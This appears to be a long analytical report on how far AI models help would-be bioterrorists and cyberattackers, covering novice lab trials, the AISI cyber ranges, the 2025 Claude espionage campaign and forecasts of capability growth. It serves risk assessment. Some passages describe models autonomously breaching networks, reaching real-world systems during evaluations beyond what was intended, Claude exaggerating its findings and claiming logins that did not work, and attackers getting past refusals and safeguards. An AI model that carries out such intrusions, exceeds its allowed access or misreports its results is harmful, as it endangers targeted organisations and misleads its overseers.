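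OpenAI came closer to this with Astra. It conceded that the model was dangerous and at first offered the advanced cyber capabilities only to a small group of testers. For everyone else, it claimed that safeguards would stop an attacker, which also requires an adversary model. In a test set of requests for forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5%, up from 59% for the previous model. An attacker who could make ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI has other protections and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, so a real attacker may not get ten equally good attempts. How much those limits help depends on how quickly OpenAI identifies a risky account and how easily the attacker can open another.

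## What do trials with novices show about AI and biological risk?

Much of the evidence about how much AI could help a would-be bioterrorist comes from a few uplift studies, which compare volunteers who have an AI model and the internet with volunteers who have only the internet. The results range from no detectable benefit to a large one, mainly because the researchers tested different models on different tasks and gave people different amounts of time.

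### Two planning studies from 2024

RAND ran the first of these experiments to attract wide attention. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports on 15 teams of three researchers who played malicious groups and planned an attack. Each person could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Four teams had only the internet, and eleven had the internet and one of two unnamed AI models from the summer of 2023. Specialists in biology and security scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). In the main comparison, which covered 12 teams with similar mixes of skills, the plans averaged 3.30 with AI and 3.52 without, a difference that chance could easily have produced.

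With only 12 teams, the study could not have detected a modest effect. The published scores are compatible with anything from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. One of the models also refused so many questions that its users went back to ordinary search engines, so the result partly measured that model's safeguards.

Who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had AI. The highest-scoring team started late and was good at getting around safeguards, but Mouton and colleagues attributed its success to diligent reading of academic papers. Its score may be too high, because fewer experts assessed its plan and they skipped the discussion that tended to lower the other scores. Two teams with little knowledge of biology or AI came last and third from last, although both had an AI model.

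OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students, who worked individually. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the rest had only the internet. In sessions of up to five hours, they answered research questions about five stages of creating a biological threat. On a 10-point scale, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher for experts with GPT-4 and 0.25 points higher for students with it, but neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI gave only the experts a version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions, so their larger gain may not have come from their expertise.

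The study's critics also disputed whether this was a null result. OpenAI had applied a statistical correction that made it harder for any result to count as significant. According to Walsh (2024) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the results would have been significant without the correction.

Neither study involved laboratory work, but people soon quoted both as if they had settled a broader question. Walsh quotes RAND as concluding that chatbots "do not increase the risk" of terrorists or other non-state groups using biological weapons, and suggests that this overstates a result about planning. OpenAI found "at most a mild uplift", but a news summary, *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, reported this as "negligible additional risk" that someone could build a weapon. NTIA's *Public Safety*, part of a US government report on open-weight models, stated in July 2024 that "No current models,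 proprietary or widely available, offer uplift on these tasks" compared with the internet. It cited the RAND study for nearby claims but not for that one.

Mouton and colleagues had been more careful, warning that they hadn't measured how far the models were from being useful to an attacker. Less than two years later, in December 2025, RAND published Brent and McKelvey's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper with the opposite message in its title.

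### The Active Site trial

For the largest public test of laboratory work, held in the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields.

Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to two groups: 77 could use AI models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. Each participant worked independently for 156 hours, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The AI group could use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

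Using low-risk materials, the participants attempted five tasks that represented the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers, who called three of these the core tasks, gave participants a goal, a fully equipped laboratory and a list of materials, some of them irrelevant, but no instructions. The scientists who judged the results didn't know who had used AI. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rate for each task.

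| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids accurately (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row was the main outcome, which Hong and colleagues registered before the trial began. Four people with AI and five without it completed all three core tasks. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

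Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Tripling the odds would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%, and the trial had roughly a one-in-four chance of producing a null result even if AI helped that much.

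The researchers later combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit is the same as before by coincidence.) The model gives about an 86% chance that AI helps at all. The researchers devised this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test, but it uses much more of what the participants did.

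Other measures also point to a modest benefit. The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner and with fewer attempts. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. (Active Site's summary gives 16 out of 17.) These results are not independent, since anyone who reaches a late step must already have passed the earlier ones.

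Some beginners can do this work. Nine of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks, and five of those nine had no AI. The same people tended to succeed at more than one task. Participants had to grow cells successfully before attempting the virus task, so anyone who completed both the virus and DNA tasks had completed all three. If success at one of those two had been unrelated to success at the other, only about four people would have completed both, rather than nine. Part of the difference is due to the trial counting the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures. The rest suggests that some beginners were much better at this than others, and a person who sets out to spend months on an attack may not be an average beginner.

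### How the novices differed from a real attacker

Some conditions of the trial made the simulated attacker stronger than a real novice would be, and others made it weaker.

| Part of the adversary model | In the trial | Compared with a real novice attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment and materials | A fully equipped laboratory with materials supplied | Stronger: a real attacker would have to find, buy and set up everything |
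| Attempts | Unlimited within the eight weeks | Stronger: a real attacker could run out of money or materials |
| Safeguards | No safety classifiers | Stronger: a real attacker would have to get past them or use another model |
| Secrecy | None needed | Stronger: a real attacker would have to hide the work |
| Difficulty | Separate tasks, some of them simplified | Stronger: a real attacker would have to join all the stages together |
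| People | One person, with no messages or posts asking for help | Weaker: a real attacker could recruit a friend or ask a stranger |
| Time | 156 hours in fixed sessions, with no study between them | Weaker: a real attacker could read at night and continue for a year |
| Practice with AI | Four hours of training, plus whatever experience people already had | Weaker: a real attacker could spend months learning to use it well |
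| Choice of model | Three companies' models from mid-2025 | Weaker: a real attacker could wait for a better one |

These differences affect two separate quantities, so they don't cancel out. A free laboratory raises the success rate in both groups, so the trial probably overstates how many novices could do the work by themselves. Poor use of AI lowers the success rate only in the AI group, so the trial may understate how much the models could help. The lack of safeguards has the opposite effect, making AI more useful than it would be to someone who kept getting refusals. In an article for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's organisers writes that nobody yet knows whether trials like this overestimate or underestimate AI's real effect.

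Participants don't seem to have gotten the most out of the models. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded a photograph, even though several of the models could examine images. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. But those who used the models more weren't significantly more successful at growing cells, so more practice of the same kind might not have helped much.

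### Experts expected more success

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the result. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. The median forecast for the internet group was 12%. Superforecasters came closest, with 16% for the AI group and 8% for the internet group.

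In this case experts overrated the threat. The virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, were furthest off, expecting 40% with AI and 30% without it. The samples were small, so the ranking of the groups is uncertain, but all of them expected AI to help more than it did.

The virologists' error was mostly about novices. The ratio of the virologists' two median forecasts is about 1.3, compared with 2.25 for the full sample. Hong and colleagues later estimated a ratio of 1.32 for the core tasks. This comparison is rough, because a ratio of medians can differ from the ratio a typical virologist had in mind. But it suggests that people who have done this work for years can forget how hard it was to learn, as the former weapons scientists did when they said that terrorists could easily build a biological weapon.

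After learning the results, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028, including accidents, fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Nearly half left their estimate unchanged. They also expected better models to help only a little. If someone repeated the trial, their median prediction was a 7% success rate with AI in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

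Parry and colleagues mention that scores on written tests have been rising faster than most forecasters expected in the near term. Forecasters thus underestimated how quickly models would learn to answer hard questions, but overestimated how much this would help a beginner in a laboratory. The forecast for 2030 could be wrong in either direction.

### Mistakes before the hands-on work

Some people took the trial as evidence that a lack of manual skill stops novices, and the DNA assembly task at first seemed to support them. Participants first chose which pieces of DNA to combine and by what method, which they could do entirely on a computer. In the AI group, 60 people got as far as requesting materials, and Hong and colleagues judged that 56 of them had asked for the right ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, so it looked as if the other 44 had known what to do but failed at the laboratory bench.

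*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a reanalysis by researchers at SecureBio and RAND, presents a different explanation. The researchers read the AI group's laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. Many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 people used a combination that couldn't work, and four more had the right combination but the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who had made a workable choice, 12 succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on step could be as high as 41%, about twice the 21% that the original count implied.

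This considerably weakens the claim that manual skill was the barrier in this task. Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had made unworkable choices and would have failed regardless of manual skill. But 17 of the 29 people with workable choices also failed, so hands-on work remained a serious obstacle. People who chose well may also have been more careful in general. If so, fewer than 41% of the other 31 would have succeeded, even with good advice.

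To estimate roughly what difference better advice could make, suppose a model had led all 60 people to a workable choice and 41% had then succeeded. About 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That would be 32% of the whole AI group, compared with 18% of the internet group. That wouldn't mean 32% could complete all three core tasks, because only 18% of the AI group completed the virus task.

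Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect advice. They report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the most damaging mistakes, and that the 2025 models handled badly written prompts much worse, so they expect that a new trial could find more uplift. However, they studied only this task and only the AI group, so they can't tell whether people with AI made more wrong choices than people without it. A week earlier, in the article by Jia and colleagues, SecureBio had also argued publicly against relying on laboratory inexperience. But the main evidence is a count from the notebooks, which another group with access to them could check.

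The results for growing cells also fit badly with a simple version of the tacit-knowledge argument. This task depends on clean technique and on judging the health of cells by eye, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Yet more than half of the internet group succeeded without a mentor, far more than the researchers had expected. AI's benefit was also clearest on this task. The only task on which AI users did worse than the internet group began with a problem they could have solved at a desk.

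### Computer-based tasks

The bad advice on that problem doesn't mean that mid-2025 models were generally poor at computer-based biology tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. (This is not the Zhang who surveyed developers' descriptions of attackers.) Ten novices from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions both with and without AI, while the other 47, who had technical backgrounds, typically did one long programming task each.

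AI raised the novices' average accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%, making them about three and a half times as accurate. The paper describes them as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer with and without AI. Its 95% interval runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the improvement.

Novices with AI did better than experts with only the internet on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which makes this result less impressive. Models often did even better alone. On one molecular biology test, they scored 49% alone, compared with 25% for novices who used them. As in the Active Site trial, people left much of the models' ability unused. Safeguards seemed to do little to slow the novices, since about 90% of those with AI gave no sign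 of trouble with them.

AI made no clear difference on one long task, where the group with AI scored 53% and the group without it 58%. Everyone in both groups had received the key scientific paper, but the models had not. Zhang and colleagues think having the paper spared participants the difficult search for information, where AI might have helped. The result is weak evidence, because refusals by the models and a missing part of the instructions also affected the task. But if this explanation is right, an attacker who already knows what to read may gain less from AI than one starting from nothing.

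Despite these results, AI could have a much smaller effect in the laboratory. Even with AI, the novices got more than four in five answers wrong. A wrong answer on a test doesn't take away credit for the right ones, but one wrong decision in the laboratory can ruin weeks of work.

### A ten-person laboratory pilot

Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, ran a much smaller test of practical work. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, gave ten employees with no laboratory experience a routine, harmless task that takes about three days. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1, a model older than those in the Active Site trial, and five had only the internet. Three people with AI succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four and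 two. (The paper puts the second figure at three, but its own counts add up to two.)

If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in AI's favour would still occur about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped people in both groups who got stuck, so the success rates are a poor guide to what a novice could do alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues present the study as a pilot and think observing how people use AI is more informative than testing for statistical significance. In early sessions, for example, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. The o1 model largely avoided such mistakes, but people complained that its long answers slowed them down.

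### Which attackers and models the trials cover

Together, the trials support some claims about AI and biological risk much better than others.

| Claim | Attacker and models tested | Support from the trials |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes a beginner several times as likely to complete laboratory work | One person with a supplied laboratory and eight weeks; mid-2025 models | Fairly good evidence against it |
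| AI gives a beginner some help in the laboratory | The same, plus five people in the Los Alamos pilot with o1 | Likely but not established |
| AI greatly improves a beginner's answers to hard biology questions | People working at a computer for up to 13 hours; mostly models from the first half of 2025 | Strong |
| AI is no use for planning an attack | Teams of three with models from 2023; individuals with GPT-4 | Weak, and out of date |
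| AI gives a trained biologist little help in the laboratory | Nobody | None |
| Current models give a beginner little help in the laboratory | Nobody | None |

The most reassuring result, which counts against a large effect in the laboratory, therefore applies to beginners working alone with models that are now more than a year old. It is good evidence that, by August 2025, models with high scores on written tests had not made such people competent at building viruses. Developers and governments had few other ways to find this out, and the forecasts show that expert opinion would have been a poor substitute.

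The trials provide almost no evidence about more skilled attackers, although *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls them the more important group to test. The OpenAI study did include experts, but they were only asked to write answers. The organiser who wrote the METR article wants researchers to start designing trials with experts now, but expects them to be much harder to run, partly because success at original research is harder to define than success at a known procedure.

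Companies also release new models faster than researchers can test them. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of full-time work, and AI companies released four leading models while it was running. Developers are starting to test models without a human assistant. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out on its own. If such a model could direct real equipment, a beginner's manual skill and ability to write prompts would matter much less.

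The METR article proposes running a large trial about every six months and using the results to check the quicker tests that companies do before each release. If a trial found a serious danger, a company could tighten the safeguards on a model already in use. The article acknowledges that this would not work for a release that nobody can reverse, such as an open-weight model.

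## How have claims that AI could not run cyberattacks fared?

Many claims that AI could not carry out a cyberattack were accurate about the model tested but out of date within months. Researchers have checked these claims faster than claims about biology because they can build a simulated company network, let an AI model attack it, and repeat the test whenever a new model appears. Biologists can't responsibly test a whole attack, and a trial with novices takes months.

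### Early doubts about finding flaws

To break into a network, an attacker usually needs a software flaw and a way to exploit it. In March 2023, OpenAI reported in its GPT-4 system card that the model was worse than existing tools at finding new flaws, and no better at exploiting flaws or moving through a network. OpenAI blamed the model's tendency to make things up and the limit on how much text it could handle at once.

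This claim may well have been true of GPT-4, but other systems soon did better. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to the US Congress, lists some of them. In the summer of 2024, an agent built on a language model found and fixed a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database, without human help. In 2025, researchers at Berkeley used that year's models to find 15 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, and Google announced about 20 more found by an agent called Big Sleep.

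Another early claim failed mainly because later testers put in more effort. In April 2024, Meta researchers published a set of security tests, CyberSecEval 2, and concluded that language models needed further work to become good at exploiting flaws. In June, Google's Project Zero gave models of the same generation ordinary programming tools, room to reason and repeated attempts, and the best score on one group of the tests rose from 0.05 to 1.00. The low scores had therefore reflected Meta's set-up at least as much as the models' abilities, though the tests were small artificial exercises and the models might still have failed against real software.

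In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that sophisticated uses of AI would probably be limited to groups with good training data, expertise and money, and that more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025. That forecast seems to have held for the period it covered. By November 2026, however, the agency partly attributed lower costs for attackers to "cheap, capable open models", according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

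### From a weak network to a hardened one

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested whether models can carry out an intrusion from start to finish. It uses cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to plan an attack, link many steps and recover from mistakes. The first two ranges were The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small corporate network, and Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

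In early 2026, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reported results for seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. None finished either of the two test ranges. The best run completed 22 of the 32 steps in one of the ranges, The Last Ones, but those steps would take a human expert only about 6 of the estimated 14 hours for the whole attack.

In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's newest model was the first to complete The Last Ones, which AISI now estimated would take a person 20 hours. The model still failed at Cooling Tower, but AISI was cautious about interpreting this failure because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network and never properly reached the industrial part. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*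 reported that a newer version of the model had also completed Cooling Tower.

| AISI's report | Model | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Seven models | The Last Ones | At best 22 of 32 steps |
| Early 2026 | Seven models | Cooling Tower | At best 3 of 7 steps |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts succeeded |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | No success |
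| May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | No success |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

At a success rate of three in ten, an attacker who could make five independent attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

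AISI warned in April that it couldn't say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. It then spent five months building Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it and the NCSC reviewed the design, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Unlike the earlier ranges, which had a weak route for the model to find, Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no planted route, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

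Two models solved the range the first time AISI used it, though AISI had expected it to stay difficult for some time. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, released about two months earlier. With twelve successes in twelve runs, the true success rate could still be as low as 78% at 95% confidence.

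GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) mentions AISI's caveat that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing power or different prompts. Thesis9 also corrects some misleading coverage, which claimed that AI did in five hours what took people five months. People spent the five months building the network, and nobody has published how long human attackers would need to break into it.

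### What a real attacker would have to add

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results apply to an attacker who has the model without those protections. The attacker could have stolen it, got past its refusals, or abused the OpenAI programme that gives vetted security professionals a less restricted version. An attacker could also wait for an open-weight model with similar abilities. An ordinary user would find an attack much harder, since GPT-6 Astra refused most of the forbidden requests in OpenAI's test set.

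Zero Energy had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders, so AISI's result provides little evidence about whether these models could avoid detection. A bank with a security team on duty all night would have a good chance of interrupting a 15-hour attack, and defenders who respond can also end a campaign after one failure by the attacker. A small water company whose only technician goes home on Friday evening might not notice an attack until Monday, and by then the attacker could have made four attempts of that length.

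A configuration mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended, though no login details. AISI compares this to an attacker who already has a foothold in the network. A real intruder would have to get that foothold first, which may not be difficult. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations over the summer, mostly by basic means. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the same period. In the next version of Zero Energy, AISI will test attacks from outside the network separately from attacks that start with a foothold.

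Some other conditions made the test harder than a real attack, and others could have made it harder or easier. The models had no internet access, so they couldn't look anything up. The network was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search. AISI describes its results as a lower bound.

RAND's amateur attacker, OC1, has a budget of $1,000, enough for five runs of GPT-6.2 Astra at the median price. If amateurs could get the model without its safeguards, a lack of money or expertise would no longer stop them from breaking into a hardened but unwatched network. Preventing such break-ins would depend on the safeguards and on people watching the network.

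### What a bigger computing budget buys

Testers measure a model's computing use in tokens, the short pieces of text that it reads and writes. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps of The Last Ones with a limit of 10 million tokens, and about 16 with a limit of 100 million. The higher limit required no extra skill from the person running the model.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed the attack in The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million could have kept saying that no model could complete it, even after Mythos Preview arrived. In AISI's suite of shorter tasks, models also needed at least 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of the tasks.

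Each tenfold increase in the token budget adds roughly the same number of steps, so each further step takes more tokens. Opus 4.6 gained about six steps from one such increase. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps on the same 100 million tokens, so switching to the newer model added about as many steps as giving the old one ten times more tokens. An attacker with little money may do better to wait for the next model than to save up for more tokens.

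Newer models also benefit more from a large computing budget, so AISI expects tests with a low limit to fall further behind what the best models can do. Extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program to see whether it works. On a set of medical questions, by contrast, every model AISI tested stopped improving within its usual budget.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

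The most disputed real case came before any of these successes. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80–90% of the work and that people had stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. A few of the intrusions succeeded.

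Several security researchers doubted that this was the milestone Anthropic described. They complained that the report contained none of the technical traces that would let other defenders look for the same intruders. Kevin Beaumont said the attackers hadn't invented anything new. Dan Tentler found it hard to believe that attackers could get such good work out of a model that frustrated everyone else. Anthropic itself reported that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have login details that didn't work, which the company called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

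The complaint about missing evidence is strong, because outsiders had to take Anthropic's word for both the percentage and the attribution. It is also unclear what 80–90% of the work means when the rest includes the most important decisions.

The complaint that AI-run attacks use no new methods matters less, because if people did only 10–20% of the work, the same staff could attack five to ten times as many targets with familiar methods. Low success rates also matter less when there are many targets. An attacker with a 10% chance of getting into each of 30 independent targets has a 96% chance of getting into at least one.

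The case didn't refute the claim that AI couldn't carry out an intrusion alone, because people still made a few of the decisions. But a state agency has plenty of people who can do that, so the need for human help offered little protection against this kind of attacker. By June 2026, Meserole was telling Congress that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced agents throughout their operations, and that fairly unskilled criminals were making money with AI-written ransomware. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, so the testimony is not an independent check on the 2025 report.

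### How much did Claude Mythos Preview change?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model was much better than earlier ones at finding and exploiting flaws, and gave only selected organisations access. Sceptics suspected exaggeration. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence and reached one conclusion about the model's ability to find flaws and a different one about its ability to exploit them.

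Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test the ability to exploit flaws, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because they had seen results for an early version of Mythos Preview.

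The evidence about finding flaws was harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to organisations that searched for flaws. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much on them.

The maintainers of curl, which is heavily checked software, had already used several AI tools before they tried Mythos Preview. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Curl is an unusually hard test because other tools had already found the easier flaws, so this result is better evidence about well-checked software than about the average program.

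Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantages in this area were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. This conclusion is sensible but not very reassuring about older models. If they could have found these flaws too, anyone who said in 2025 that AI couldn't was wrong, and nobody had yet spent enough money to show it.

Meserole argues that the abilities of the 2026 models were on trend and should not have surprised anyone. In early 2025, researchers predicted that the best score on a software engineering benchmark would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models then scored around 80%, and Mythos Preview later reached 93%. This need not conflict with Epoch AI's estimate, because a model can be on trend in general programming and ahead of trend in exploiting flaws. But the trend means that claims about what AI could not do were often predictably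 wrong.

### Why attacks lagged behind the tests

A model that can attack a network in a test may not lead to more attacks. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that a capability test identifies a possible danger but gives little evidence of how often criminals will use the capability or how much damage they will do. Criminals adopt a tool if it cuts their costs, lets them attack more victims, requires little skill or helps them avoid defences.

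Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, where criminals send deceptive messages to steal money or passwords. Language models could write convincing messages by late 2022, yet the FBI saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023. An industry group recorded a sudden drop in phishing that year after a provider of free web addresses shut down. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the messages was probably not what limited the criminals, but accept that slow adoption could also explain the figures.

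Lukošiūtė and Swanda also studied people who use a chatbot as an assistant during an attack. The models usually complied with realistic requests but were only moderately accurate, and they judged the risk moderate. That was a reasonable conclusion about a person asking a chatbot questions in early 2025, but it doesn't cover an agent that carries out most of the attack itself.

Later events fit the idea of a delay. In September 2026, Martin reported that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates but that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. On November 3, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts still hadn't seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The two statements are about slightly different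 things, but together they suggest that attacks can increase for weeks before officials are ready to say so.

The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses exploited in these attacks were new, and that the tools gave attackers no abilities they couldn't already get. AI had made the attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent. The narrower claim that AI would not invent new kinds of attack has so far held for these incidents, but the number of victims rose.

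In December 2025, Murray and colleagues tried to include the factors that capability tests leave out. For each of nine scenarios, they estimated the four factors in their formula (attackers, attempts, success rate and harm), assuming attackers used little or no AI. They then asked how each factor would change if a model reached a given score on two security benchmarks. They ran many simulations with values drawn at random from these estimates, which produced a range for the yearly damage instead of a single number.

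Estimating expected damage can give a different answer from a capability test. Suppose 100 criminals each make ten attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000. The expected damage is $1 million a year. If AI raises all four factors by half, the damage rises to about $5.1 million. A test of success rates would show only the change from 2% to 3%.

The best AI of the time had already increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. The estimates rose further for a future AI that could reliably do every task in both benchmarks. Mythos Preview completed every task in one of them, Cybench, about four months later. The underlying estimates are very uncertain, so these results are better evidence of how quickly such a forecast needs updating than of how much damage to expect.

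### How long a claim lasts

The dates and assumed attackers show how differently these claims have aged.

| Claim | Attacker assumed | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2023: GPT-4 is worse than existing tools at finding new flaws | No budget or time given | Another agent found a flaw in SQLite about 17 months later |
| NCSC, January 2024: advanced uses are unlikely before 2025 | Groups with data, expertise and money | Seems to have held until 2025, but cheap open models were helping attackers by late 2026 |
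| Meta, April 2024: models are not yet good at exploiting flaws | No budget or time given | Google got far higher scores two months later |
| Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025: AI assistants pose only moderate risk | Someone asking a chatbot for technical help | Agents were doing much more of the work by late 2025 |
| AISI, April 2026: Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower | Someone with network access and 100 million tokens | A newer version finished it a month later |
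| OpenAI, by August 2026: GPT-5.6 Sol is below the Critical level | No human help with the attack | Still stands for Sol, but GPT-6 Astra reached Critical in September |

This record probably overrepresents claims that failed, because few people write about a claim that stays true. Some limits have lasted so far. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, up from 34 for Sol, but left 140 unsolved.

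A model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, can be used to estimate how long a claim will last. METR, the organisation best known for this measure, defines a task's length as the time a skilled person would need to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes fitting a curve that relates task length to the model's chance of success. The usual time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. The model itself may take less time, for example finishing a 20-hour task in one hour.

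*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks whose answers testers can check. The time horizon on METR's tasks, which are mostly about software, was doubling about every 3.6 months.

Suppose someone claimed on that date that AI couldn't carry out an intrusion that would take a skilled person 200 hours. Going from 27 to 200 hours takes log₂(200/27), or about 2.9, doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, a model would reach 200 hours in about 10.4 months, around the beginning of October 2027. By the same calculation, a claim about a task ten times as long as the current time horizon would hold for only about a year.

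The forecast depends heavily on the doubling time, and estimates of it have quickly gone out of date. AISI, which uses a stricter standard of 80% reliability for its own cyber tasks, estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. Two new models then beat the faster trend. With a doubling time of eight months, the 200-hour task would be 23 months away. AISI also found that the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper with a token budget of 50 million per task than with 2.5 million.

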